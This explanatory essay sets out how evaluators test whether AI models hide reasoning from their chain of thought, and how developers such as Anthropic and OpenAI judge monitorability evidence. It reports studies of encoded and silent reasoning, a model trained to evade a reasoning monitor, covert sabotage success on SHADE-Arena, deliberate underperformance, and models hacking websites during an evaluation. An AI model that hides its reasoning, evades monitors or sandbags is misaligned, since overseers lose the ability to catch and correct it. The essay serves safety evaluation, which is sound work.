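# Setting thresholds in advance for evidence of hidden reasoning in AI models

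## What the tests of chain-of-thought reliance measure

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before answering, it can write out intermediate steps, such as restating the problem, trying a method, or checking a sum. This text is the model's chain of thought (CoT). Prompting a model to write such steps raises its accuracy on many problems, and since 2024 developers have trained reasoning models, which write at length before they answer or act.

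Overseers also read the chain of thought, or have another model read it, for signs that the system is about to do something it shouldn't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a CoT monitor as an automated reader that flags suspicious cases so that someone can block the action or look more closely. It notes that models often write plainly that they are exploiting a flaw in their training reward or obeying an instruction planted on a website. But informing a monitor is different from helping to produce an answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that training shapes the text to yield a rewarded answer, and that nothing in this process ensures the text keeps the information a monitor would need.

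The worry is that a model may do hidden reasoning, which is computation that affects the answer but that nobody can read from the chain of thought. Some hidden reasoning is always present, since a model performs billions of numerical operations to produce each token. It becomes material when there is enough of it to change a decision about deploying or overseeing the model.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reason in the open: the task may require it, or the model may simply tend to do it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through a token the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write out its steps but may do so out of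 propensity, which a change in training could remove.

When the model does not need the text, the reasoning may be post-hoc, meaning the model writes it after the answer is settled. Post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate, as a person's later account of a snap judgement can be, but it has no part in producing the answer.

Evaluators try to tell these cases apart by altering or removing the chain of thought and checking how the answers change. As a running example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 80% right with its own chain of thought, 30% with none, and 78% with a paraphrase of its chain of thought.

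### Removing the chain of thought

The simplest test asks every question twice, once with room to reason and once without. Forcing an immediate answer takes some care, because a model with a habit of reasoning will reason if it can. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, begin the model's reply for it with the word "Answer:", which leaves it nothing to write but the answer. The difference between the two accuracies is the reliance gap:

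> reliance gap = accuracy with the chain of thought − accuracy without it = 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points

A small reliance gap is worrying because it means the model can do the work without writing anything down, so a reader of the text has no assurance that the work is there. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced most of the tests in this section, found that a 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% on easy grade-school science questions with or without written reasoning. By contrast, *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) chose puzzles because a small model could hardly solve them without written reasoning. On one of them, accuracy rose from 18% without it to 100% with it, a gap of 82 points.

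The gap between a model's scores with and without reasoning depends on the questions as well as the model. Any capable model shows a small gap on easy questions, because a model that scores 96% without reasoning has little room to improve. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses reasoning only on tasks hard enough to require it. The answer format also matters. If the 1,000 questions offer four choices each, guessing alone yields 25%, so a score of 30% without reasoning is barely better than chance. The same score on free-answer questions would show a real ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

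The tests can also give false reassurance by overstating how much a model depends on its visible reasoning. Liu and colleagues warn that removing the reasoning may put some models in an unfamiliar situation, where they do badly for reasons other than needing the text. This inflates the reliance gap.

### Paraphrasing it

A large reliance gap shows that the model relies on something in the text, but that may not be the reasoning a human reader sees. A model could in principle use encoded reasoning, in which the text reads as ordinary reasoning but the choice of synonyms or punctuation carries the information it relies on.

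To look for hidden reasoning, an evaluator has a second model paraphrase the chain of thought and replaces the original with the paraphrase. The tested model then answers.

> paraphrase drop = accuracy with the original chain of thought − accuracy with the paraphrase = 80% − 78% = 2 points

In the paraphrase test, a large drop in accuracy is alarming, unlike a large reliance gap. If accuracy collapses when only the wording changes, the model was relying on something in the wording that a reader would miss. Accuracy will also drop if a careless paraphraser loses a digit, so evaluators who see a large drop should check the paraphrases before concluding that the model is using a code.

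It helps to set the drop against what the chain of thought was contributing in the first place. The retained share is the fraction of the reliance gap that survives the paraphrase:

> retained share = (accuracy with the paraphrase − accuracy without reasoning) ÷ reliance gap = (78 − 30) ÷ 50 = 96%

Small details of procedure can decide the result. Chains of thought usually end with the answer, so if a test paraphrases the whole chain, the model can still copy the answer from the last line, whatever happened to the earlier steps. Lanham and colleagues avoided this by paraphrasing only the beginning and letting the model write the rest. They also withheld the question from the paraphrasing model to make it less likely to add its own solution. Accuracy with paraphrases closely matched the original on almost all of their eight tasks. This is good evidence about one model in 2023, although *A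 Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) gives grounds to doubt that paraphrasing removes every kind of code.

### Replacing it with filler

A model might need the reasoning text to be there even if its content doesn't matter. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, and the model might use those passes to work on the problem without showing that work in the text. An evaluator can test this by replacing the reasoning with meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, and comparing the results with those the model gets when it answers immediately.

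> filler gain = accuracy with filler tokens − accuracy with no reasoning tokens

A clearly positive filler gain is worrying, since the model is doing useful work over text with nothing in it to read. (The running example has no filler condition, so the figures here come from real models.)

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots and saw no increase in accuracy, and a slight fall on some tasks. More recent tests have found that filler helps some models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave filler to DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, and its accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. Baherwani and colleagues ran 13 models on the same 1,000 problems per task, with counting as the filler. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on multi-step arithmetic and 10 on four-digit multiplication, while Qwen3-235B lost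 about a point on arithmetic and was flat on multiplication. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, deserves less weight because that model's interface does not let outsiders write the start of its reply, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that selection effects may have influenced the result.

Brauer and colleagues have the better evidence that the gain from filler comes from hidden work on the question. They took the internal states stored at the filler positions in one problem and transplanted them into a matched problem. In a test on simple facts plus addition, the first problem's answer then rose from around 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of candidate answers. They could also decode the intermediate values from those states most of the time, so an auditor with access to the model's internals may see work that a reader of the text cannot. But Baherwani and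 colleagues found that on one multiplication test, the benefit persisted even when they prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question at all. Some of the gain must then come from something other than hidden work on the question, such as a shift in how the model distributes its attention.

The choice of filler also matters a great deal. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, and on Qwen3-235B the kinds that hurt most with no worked examples in the prompt helped most with five or ten. On another Qwen model, lists of words reduced multiplication accuracy to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped following the answer format. A filler gain of zero with one kind of filler is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot use any kind.

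Filler also changes how to read the reliance gap. If the model in the running example gained 11 points from filler, as Opus 4.5 did on arithmetic, it would score 41% with no readable reasoning, and only 39 of the gap's 50 points would depend on what the text contains.

Liu and colleagues worked out what pattern each fault should produce across these tests. They measure how probable the model's original answer remains after each change, which is a finer measure than accuracy. They replace the reasoning with a passage about an unrelated problem, whereas others replace it with dots. They call reasoning "internalised" when the model does it silently over text whose content is irrelevant.

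| Kind of reasoning | Remove the text | Paraphrase it | Swap in unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | answer less probable | little change | answer less probable |
| Encoded | answer less probable | answer less probable | answer less probable |
| Internalised | answer less probable | little change | little change |
| Post-hoc | little change | no firm prediction | no firm prediction |

Removing the chain of thought cannot by itself distinguish healthy reasoning from encoded or internalised reasoning, because all three produce a large reliance gap. An evaluator who reports only that gap has ruled out post-hoc reasoning but little else.

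### Truncating or corrupting it

The remaining test leaves part of the reasoning in place. In the truncation version, the evaluator cuts the chain of thought after its first sentence, demands an answer, then does the same after the second sentence, and so on to the end. The figure of interest is how often the early answer matches the final one:

> match rate after step *i* = share of questions on which the answer forced after step *i* equals the final answer

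A high match rate early in the text is a bad sign because it suggests that the model had already settled on its answer and that the rest of the reasoning is post-hoc. In the corruption version, the evaluator inserts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue from there. If the final answer rarely changes, the model may be ignoring what it wrote. It may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which is close to the opposite. The evaluator has to read the continued text to tell which happened.

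Lanham and colleagues found that reliance on the chain of thought varied widely between tasks. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, from 42% to 43%, yet the truncation measure showed more reliance on reasoning there than on any other task except algebra. The reasoning changed many answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better, so accuracy barely moved. Using the reliance gap alone is therefore risky, because it measures the net change in accuracy and can be near zero even when the reasoning matters a lot.

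Newer reasoning models write far longer chains, and much of that length seems to come after the model has decided on its answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence written by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. The answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, across five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its eventual answer. This measure can count more tokens as surplus than the first, because a model can reach an answer, abandon it and come back. Datta and colleagues saw about three brief flips of this kind per chain on multiple-choice and numerical questions. In the *Reasoning Theater* (2026) experiments on MMLU, a broad set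 of exam questions, the final answer could be recovered from the model's internal activity well before the text showed any commitment to it.

The later text can still be useful despite these results, because some of it checks earlier work, even though the checks usually confirm that work. Some parts of the text also matter more than others. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a comparison of seven kinds of interference in which early disruptions did more damage than late ones. The truncation results do show that the length of a chain of thought doesn't indicate how much the model relies on it.

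The extreme case has a name, causal bypass: the model produces an answer that does not depend on the reasoning beside it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, test for it inside the network. They run a model with its chain of thought, then overwrite the internal states at the positions of that text with states from a run that had no reasoning. If the correct answer becomes much less probable, the model was using the text. To make sure that the damage is specific, they overwrite an equal number of unrelated positions and compare:

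> CoT-mediated influence = (loss from overwriting the reasoning − loss from overwriting other positions) ÷ (sum of the two losses)

The loss is the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability, and negative results count as zero. A score of zero means complete bypass. Four of the eight test prompts scored zero, including both factual questions, while one logic problem reached 0.56. Results from eight prompts on a model of half a billion parameters cannot establish how common bypass is in large systems. But the experiment does show that a model can write a fluent rationale and make no detectable use of it.

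### Faithfulness and monitorability

The tests so far measure reliance, meaning whether the answer depends on the text. People who cite them usually want to draw a conclusion about faithfulness or monitorability instead. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is whether a given reader, human or machine, can detect the behaviour in question from the text.

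Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for either property does not establish the other, and they offer a case in each direction. In the first, models analysed computer code for security flaws. Suppressing an internal direction associated with the stated reasoning changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the reasoning was connected to the answer. But the jury of three language models that graded the analyses performed poorly. Even though it saw the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, it graded one model's analyses correctly only 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%.

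In the second case, a prompt claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and this swayed some models. A monitor identified the swayed answers in all 22 cases. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to locate the mechanism inside the model failed. The monitoring worked, but the tests did not show whether the reasoning was faithful.

I find the argument for separating the two persuasive, even though both case studies are small, because the conclusion needs only one clear example in each direction. Anwar and colleagues give a more extreme example of monitorability failing. They trained a small model to pass the visible tests on programming problems while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor then caught 1.4% of the cases where the model cheated.

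Li and colleagues describe oversight as a chain of links, from the model's computation to its text, from the text to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. They want anyone making a claim to name the target property and say whether each link was tested or assumed. They note that controlled edits and truncations provide evidence about the link from text to answer. The four tests examine this link. The 50-point gap in the running example is evidence that this model's answers to questions like these depend on its written reasoning, but not that a reviewer would notice a plan for sabotage.

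Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to specify which property it applies to. Requiring a reliance gap of at least 30 points sets a threshold for dependence, while requiring the monitor to catch at least 90% of planted misbehaviour sets one for monitorability. A model could meet either requirement and fail the other.

### From a gap to a threshold

After naming the property, evaluators must still choose the number, which involves three terms from statistics. The model's 80% comes from one sample of 1,000 questions, and another 1,000 of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would enclose the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions. For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 questions, it runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. The paraphrased score of 78% lies inside that range,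 but this does not settle whether the 2-point drop is real. Both scores come from the same questions, so the proper calculation compares them question by question.

A confidence interval accounts for chance but doesn't establish how large a drop matters. For that, the evaluator needs a margin, the largest drop they will treat as immaterial. A true drop of 2 points is immaterial with a margin of 5 points but counts as a finding with a margin of 1 point.

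Both margins sound reasonable, so an evaluator who has already seen the 2 can pick whichever gives the verdict they hoped for, perhaps without noticing. The standard defence is pre-registration, in which the evaluator writes a dated record of the hypotheses, the margin and the analysis, and publishes it or lodges it with someone else before collecting the data.

Developers already publish results from tests like these, but there is no agreed threshold for judging the gaps they report. Korbak and colleagues, who urge developers to use monitorability scores in decisions about training and deployment, concede that it is "unclear what level of monitorability is sufficient" for safety in a given domain. How large a gap should change a decision, who should set that threshold, and when?

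## How developers and reviewers judge this evidence now

AI companies publish their test results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on evidence about hidden reasoning in its risk reports of February, April and August 2026. Its argument is reasonable but mostly qualitative, and readers can seldom tell what result would have led to a different conclusion.

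### Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company used widely in-house but released to only a few customers. A model that could do complex work silently might carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. It might also silently work out that it was being tested, and behave well until the test ended.

Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It therefore argues only that Mythos Preview probably can't do much step-by-step reasoning about anything it leaves out of its text, because that reasoning would have to fit inside a single forward pass (one trip through the network's layers). If so, a model can hide a motive more easily than a long plan.

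Anthropic supports the claim with the kinds of test that Lanham and colleagues introduced. One measures the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate without a chain of thought. Anthropic writes that the model's time horizon on maths is "much higher" with a chain of thought than without one. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning left its maths performance "not hindered". Filler tokens help it only "to a limited extent", and the work it does with them must be almost entirely parallel because nothing passes from one step to the next in readable form.

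Anthropic concludes from this that it has "a fairly strong reason" to think Mythos Preview is much less capable when working covertly than when working openly, at least on tasks that need sequential reasoning. It also says that it has not tested the model without a chain of thought on the full range of dangerous tasks, and that some of these, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not need much reasoning.

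### What lies behind the adjectives

Anthropic does not quantify "much higher" for Mythos Preview, and in a footnote to that sentence it says it removed some content to protect intellectual property. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated in December 2025 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a no-CoT horizon of 3.5 minutes on maths problems, and that the horizon of leading models had been doubling about every nine months. He had no timings from real people, so he asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical entrant in a US maths competition would need for each problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, uses Greenblatt's problems and difficulty estimates and puts both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeats the problem five times.

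Even with the missing figures, the comparison would be an odd basis for a safety argument, because the risk depends on how much the model can do without a chain of thought, and that amount can grow while the ratio stays high. Suppose a later model could do an hour's work with no chain of thought and a forty-hour week's work with one. Its horizon with a chain of thought would still be "much higher", by a factor of forty, but an hour of silent work might be enough for sabotage.

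In the February report, Opus 4.6 scored well without a chain of thought on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems mostly take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributes this apparent sign of strong hidden reasoning to leakage, meaning that the problems were in the model's training data. The model's much shorter horizon on uncontaminated problems supports this explanation. But an evaluator who chooses the benchmark only after seeing both results can discard the alarming one, and may have a weaker reason for doing so in a future case.

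The Mythos Preview system card describes the paraphrase test, which followed a procedure that Roger had tried on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Anthropic used 9,000 maths transcripts from Mythos Preview's training to train two copies of the base model, one on the original reasoning and the other on versions paraphrased by Claude Sonnet 4. If the wording had carried a code that helped with the maths, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The two copies performed about equally well, so Anthropic inferred that a human could probably understand most of the information the model uses on maths.

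This result is decent evidence against encoded reasoning in maths. The test differs from swapping a paraphrase into a model's own chain of thought because it measures what a fresh copy can learn from the text. A code too subtle for the copy to learn from 9,000 examples would also leave the two scores equal. Anthropic used reasoning from an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, and expects the final model to behave similarly.

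The system card describes the two scores as "very similar" and shows them in a chart with 95% confidence intervals. It doesn't specify how large a difference would have counted as a problem. The risk update uses a stronger phrase for the same result, "not hindered". Either phrase could describe the 2-point drop in the running example, and might also describe a 4-point drop if the intervals were wide enough to overlap.

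The update gives no figure for filler. Whether a gain like the 11.2 points that Baherwani and colleagues found for Opus 4.5 is "limited" depends on what the extra work could accomplish.

### The same argument from February to August

Anthropic made nearly the same case for Opus 4.6 in February, but by April it had quietly softened two claims. In February, it wrote that information missing from the written reasoning "cannot be used" in sequential thinking, and that confinement to a forward pass "steeply limits" what a model can do with that information. In April, it wrote that the benefits of written reasoning "probably don't include" the missing information, and it dropped the word "steeply." These look like honest corrections, but readers can't tell which result prompted them or how much more the claims could be weakened before the conclusion failed.

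A more serious change concerns training. The February report states without qualification that Anthropic does not train models in ways that directly push their reasoning to look a particular way. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Such training could teach a model to write reasoning that earns higher rewards, and Anthropic does not know whether it did.

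The conclusion about hidden reasoning stayed much the same. That may well be right, since a paraphrase test gives more direct evidence about encoded reasoning than a model's training history does. But Anthropic had not said beforehand how much exposure would be too much, so outsiders can't tell whether the finding was too small to matter or the company explained it away.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the first claim in Anthropic's August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence is that the models do badly at reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of the chain of thought, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Anthropic accepts that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too, and it lists that possibility among its concerns. It raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment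 from "very low" in the February and April reports to "low", citing increased uncertainty.

Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, though he points out that Anthropic doesn't define "covert". "Strong" needs a definition just as much, because the models are getting better at covert reasoning. By April, covert success on one test had risen from about 0% to 3.8% among attempts with long chains of thought. Anthropic writes that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Models can improve a lot through a series of small increases without a developer having to call their abilities strong in any single report.

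### Results that would have changed the conclusion

The February report contains something close to a set of advance thresholds. Anthropic lists the claims its argument about sabotage depends on and gives an example for each of a circumstance that would put the claim in doubt unless further investigation resolved the concern. Several of these circumstances include numbers, such as fewer than 25 technical staff being able to see how a model behaves in a risky setting. Another is a new model having at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as its predecessor.

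The most relevant figures come from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in text that the monitor read, and 16% of the time when it had no room to reason. Anthropic names a score above 60% as a clear reason for concern, though it concedes that the test lacks human baselines or any other basis for "a crisply defined threshold for concern". A separate entry in the list sets almost the same threshold. It applies if a new method allows a model to fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 did. Opus 4.6 failed 82% of the time with monitored reasoning, so the model would have to fail less than 41% of the time, or succeed more than 59% of the time.

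Anthropic doesn't explain why the threshold should be 60% rather than 30%, but its own argument can be used to check the choice. It expects that it would restrict a model after detecting a handful of sabotage attempts. If every failure leads to detection and a plan needs five independent successes in a row, a model that succeeds 60% of the time would complete the plan with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. At a success rate of 18%, the probability falls to about 0.02%. A 60% threshold for concern is therefore defensible for plans of that kind, but it is far too lenient for a plan that needs only one success, and Anthropic describes several of its risk pathways as needing misaligned actions only at low frequency.

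Hidden reasoning has no such number. The nearest entry describes a new model with "a qualitatively different reasoning mechanism" that moves dramatically more of its reasoning out of readable text. This would cover a change of design, but not clearly a model of the ordinary design whose no-CoT horizon had grown from three minutes to thirty. An entry on general reasoning gains would probably prompt a new assessment of such a model, but it doesn't specify what result assessors should look for.

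Anthropic's April update has a section on observations that could change the risk assessment, but it lists none. Anthropic writes that many findings could make parts of the assessment inapplicable to a future model, and that it will probably repeat the analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the result.

### OpenAI's monitorability scores

OpenAI has focused more on measuring whether a monitor reading the chain of thought can catch problems. Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the evaluator changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must recognise that the change affected the model's behaviour. In a process test, the monitor must identify how the model reached its answer. In an outcome-property test, it must judge whether the result has a particular feature,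 such as code that cheats to pass the checks. The score combines how well the monitor catches real cases with how well it avoids false alarms.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. The team also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. A developer could make that trade now, but to decide whether it justifies the extra computing power, the developer would need to know what level of monitorability is enough.

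The paper concludes that most leading models are "fairly, but not perfectly" monitorable, and that reinforcement learning at its current scale does not "materially" reduce the monitorability score. Although these findings rest on extensive measurement, readers must still decide for themselves what "fairly" and "materially" mean.

### What outside reviewers add

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, which is nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February report. METR read an unredacted copy and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in some places.

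Access of this kind partly answers the complaint about missing figures, since a reviewer can check numbers the public cannot see. It helps more when the reviewer tells the public whether the hidden material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A similar sentence about the Mythos Preview horizons would burden Anthropic very little.

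Having access to the figures does not mean Anthropic would notice a problem, and Mowshowitz doubts that it would. He points to an evaluation in which AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large-scale retrospective review.

That doubt is more damaging than a disagreement about the rating. If Anthropic's tests would have produced the same results under a higher risk, they give little reason to believe that the risk is low, whatever threshold anyone sets. Much of Anthropic's case also rests on the models' weak covert abilities, so it matters a good deal how well anyone has measured those abilities, including silent reasoning.

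### A safety case that needs a threshold

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Julian Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes one in two parts. The developer must show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without its chain of thought, and that monitoring would detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible.

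The word "lacks" in the first part implies a threshold, because no finite test can show that a model's chance of success is exactly zero. The developer has to name a success rate on dangerous tasks below which it will treat the capability as absent. This threshold applies to the score without a chain of thought, not to the reliance gap. If the 1,000 questions in the running example were sabotage tasks, the model would fail Schulz's first requirement despite its reassuring 50-point reliance gap, because it succeeds 30% of the time without a chain of thought. A model that scored 1% without a chain of thought and 3% with one would pass under any limit above 1%, even though its gap would be only two points.

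Opus 4.6 scored 18% on SHADE-Arena with monitored reasoning and 16% without. On a reliance test, the 2-point difference would suggest that the model hardly needs its chain of thought for covert work. But Anthropic is reassured by how low both scores are. For this purpose, the scores themselves are a better guide than the difference between them, partly because the difference combines two effects. Written reasoning may help the model with the side task, and it also gives the monitor more to read.

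Schulz's first requirement also affects how the evaluator should run the test. A model in ordinary use can write harmless text while it works on something else, so the silent condition should include filler, repeated questions or anything else that raises the score without making the reasoning readable. It should also include some training on the task, in case the model is holding back. Anthropic did not fine-tune Mythos Preview on its covert tasks and acknowledges that it cannot rule out deliberate underperformance on them. One sound reason it gives for not fine-tuning is that training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning would teach the model to evade that monitor and exaggerate what it could otherwise do.

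### Judgement or fixed numbers

A reasonable argument for leaving these decisions to judgement is that the measures are new, and a threshold fixed today can lose its meaning within months. Between the February report and the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave SHADE-Arena a stronger monitor, and the same model, Opus 4.6, fell from 18% to between 0% and 3% when its reasoning was monitored. A 60% threshold set for the old monitor would be close to useless with the new one, because a model could become far more dangerous than Opus 4.6 and still score well below it.

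Developers also draw on many kinds of evidence, and a strict limit on one test could override better information from the rest. Anthropic reports that it found the detailed lists of required controls in its earlier safety policy "overly rigid". On a test of automated AI research described in the February report, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times faster, exceeding Anthropic's threshold of 300. The company still decided that the model did not need the next level of safeguards, relying mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. It described the decision as falling in "a gray zone".

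A threshold that is changed or ignored the first time a model crosses it has not constrained anyone, even if the staff were right that 300 was a poor choice. Mowshowitz expects that when a model crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, the developer will usually change the line or find a reason to ignore it. He accepts some revisions, but he thinks the bar for revising a rule is too low when a release is waiting on the result, because that is when people are best at finding reasons to revise it.

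The appeal to many lines of evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because the lines are not independent. If the models' covert abilities are greater than Anthropic believes, the alignment tests, the monitoring and the experience with earlier models all become less informative. Anthropic in effect accepts this when it says that many of its claims depend on its first claim.

The case for fixing thresholds in advance is stronger than the case against it, provided that crossing one doesn't settle the matter automatically. Anthropic's February list already takes a workable form, in which a result past the threshold puts the claim in doubt until someone investigates and explains it. The developer still uses its judgement, but it has to do so openly and against a threshold it chose before seeing the result. If the test changes, as SHADE-Arena did, the developer can rescore an old model on the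 new version and adjust the threshold before testing the new model. Developers can do all of this before the measures are mature.

Setting a threshold in advance requires someone to choose its units. Repeating the question lengthened the no-CoT horizon of Opus 4.6 from 2.4 minutes to 3.3. That gain can be reported as less than a minute or as 38%, and readers are likely to react quite differently to each.

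## What relative figures did to medical decisions

Doctors and drug regulators have struggled with this problem for decades. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 2% to 1%. Its maker can say that it halves the risk, which is the relative reduction, or that it lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is the absolute reduction. The maker can also give the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take the drug to prevent one death, in this case 100. All three figures describe the same result, but people respond to them differently.

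### The 1995 pill warning

On 18 October 1995, Britain's Medicines Control Agency sent letters to 190,000 doctors and pharmacists about seven brands of contraceptive pill. The government's expert advisers, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, had seen new evidence that, compared with older pills, these "third-generation" pills carried about twice the risk of venous thrombosis (a blood clot in a vein). The news reached broadcasters the next morning, before many doctors had read the letter (Hansard, 1995). About 1.5 million British women, half of those on the pill, were taking one of the seven brands, according to The Pharma Letter's *Panic follows UK's oral contraceptive warning*.

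In *Making sense of health statistics* (2009), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reports that about 1 in every 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with about 2 in 7,000 on the newer pills. The relative increase was 100%, and the absolute increase was 1 in 7,000. He reports an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year, which cost the health service £4–6 million, and argues that absolute figures would have prevented the panic.

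His risk figures agree with the official ones. A minister's written answer in Hansard (1996) gives the government's estimates as of 13 October 1995, which were about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on the older pills and 30 on the newer ones. *Risk of idiopathic cardiovascular death and nonfatal venous thromboembolism* (Jick, Jick and colleagues, 1995) used British general-practice records and found relative risks of 2.2 and 2.1 for the two newer ingredients, or about 16 extra clots a year per 100,000 women.

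The doubling itself was less certain. Spitzer and colleagues (1996), in *Third generation oral contraceptives and risk of venous thromboembolic disorders*, estimated the ratio at 1.5, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.1. The European medicines regulator, now called the EMA, accepted in 2001 that the newer pills carried a higher risk, but judged the absolute increase small.

It is harder to say what the warning caused. *Risk Communication*, an encyclopedia entry by Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, reports 13,600 additional abortions and 26,000 additional conceptions. Official statistics reported by The Independent show that the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 the following June, and suggest that one in twenty pill users may have stopped because of the warning. These are comparisons over time, so they can't rule out other causes, though the timing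 makes the warning a very likely one. *Statistical illiteracy undermines informed shared decision making* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2008) gives the cost of the additional abortions as £46 million. Someone probably lost the dash in "4–6", since £46 million would mean about £3,500 per abortion.

Gigerenzer's claim that absolute figures would have prevented the panic is the weakest part of the story. The announcement did put the newer pills' thrombosis risk in context, as roughly half that of pregnancy, and it told women to keep taking the pills until they had seen a doctor. According to The Independent's *The risks of telling all*, the committee also announced absolute rates, although the rate the newspaper printed for the newer pills matches the one ministers gave for the older pills. Many women heard the news before their doctors could advise them, which probably made the panic worse.

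Absolute figures may not have helped much. The committee later recommended wording for patient leaflets, and *Official warnings on thromboembolism risk with oral contraceptives fail to inform users* reports a test of that wording on 186 women. Fewer than 12% of the better-educated group fully understood the absolute risks of taking the pill and of being pregnant.

So the episode shows that news of a doubled risk can frighten people despite official reassurance, but it doesn't show how much of the fear came from the word "twice". To measure that, researchers need to change only the format of the risk figure and keep everything else the same.

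### Experiments on the same result in two formats

At a rural American teaching hospital, researchers asked patients in a waiting room to choose between two drugs for a hypothetical serious disease. The drugs were equally effective, but the questionnaire gave the benefit of one in relative terms and of the other in absolute terms. Of 470 patients, 56.8% chose the drug with the relative figure, 14.7% chose the drug with the absolute one, and only 15.5% said they had no preference. Further questions suggested that patients preferred the relative figure because they ignored the underlying risk of the disease and reasoned as if they were certain to get it. Among people certain to die without treatment, halving the risk would save 50 in every 100.

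The format can also affect whether people accept treatment at all. *What do we know about communicating risk* describes an experiment on patients with high blood pressure. They rarely refused treatment when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction, but 23% refused when they saw the absolute reduction, 32% when they saw the number needed to treat, and 56% when they saw their own probability of benefiting.

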